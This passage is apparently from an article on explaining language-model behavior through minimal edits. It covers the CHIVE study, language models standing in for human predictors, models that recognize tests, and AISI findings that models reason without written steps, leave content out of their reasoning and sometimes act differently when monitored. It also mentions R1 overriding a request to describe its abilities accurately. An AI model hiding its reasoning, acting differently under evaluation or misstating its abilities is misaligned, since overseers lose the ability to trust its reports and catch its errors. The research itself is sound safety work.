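In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for informative edits. Their program, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations. A language model then tries 5 to 15 edits to find the cause, with 30 responses per prompt in the main tests. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code had inputs named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could return. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. The two versions work like a good contrastive pair because the code does the same thing under both sets of names.

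Some edits change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues filtered these out, along with cases where behavior shifted for no apparent reason, such as when a slight rewording changed a character's name from Sarah to Anna. They then asked other language models to predict whether an edit would change the behavior. Tools that read the target model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

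Results from these non-human predictors may not apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly replace human participants with language models because human studies are hard to scale, but warns that the models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to test. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of two language models by about 30 and 15 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

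### Recognizing a test and hiding the reasoning

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently as a result. In the funding task, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs. It behaved almost identically in these runs and the others, so Singh and colleagues concluded that it noticed the artificial setting without adjusting its behavior. They also excluded the runs that mentioned a test from their analysis.

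One commenter pointed out that the model might recognize the test every time but mention it only occasionally. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't would then reveal nothing, and removing the runs that mention it would still leave runs in which the model recognized it. An edit could also make a story less believable and change the model's behavior for that reason alone. Overseers can check whether the model mentions a test more often after an edit, but this check depends on what the model writes.

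Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

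The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions, but it found that they sometimes behave differently when monitored.

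This weakens the method for an overseer in two ways. Singh and colleagues got the idea that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self from reading its reasoning, and without that text they might never have thought of changing the note's author. They also used the reasoning to check whether their edits had worked. They learned from it that R1 was overriding the request for an accurate picture of its abilities, and that the casual number game had introduced the idea of a hidden trick.

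An overseer can compare behavior before and after an edit without any written reasoning from the model. But the result is harder to interpret if the overseer can't tell how the model understood the edit. Singh and colleagues recommend making the same intended change in several unrelated ways. If different wordings all shift the behavior in the same direction, a side effect of any one wording is less likely to explain the shift.
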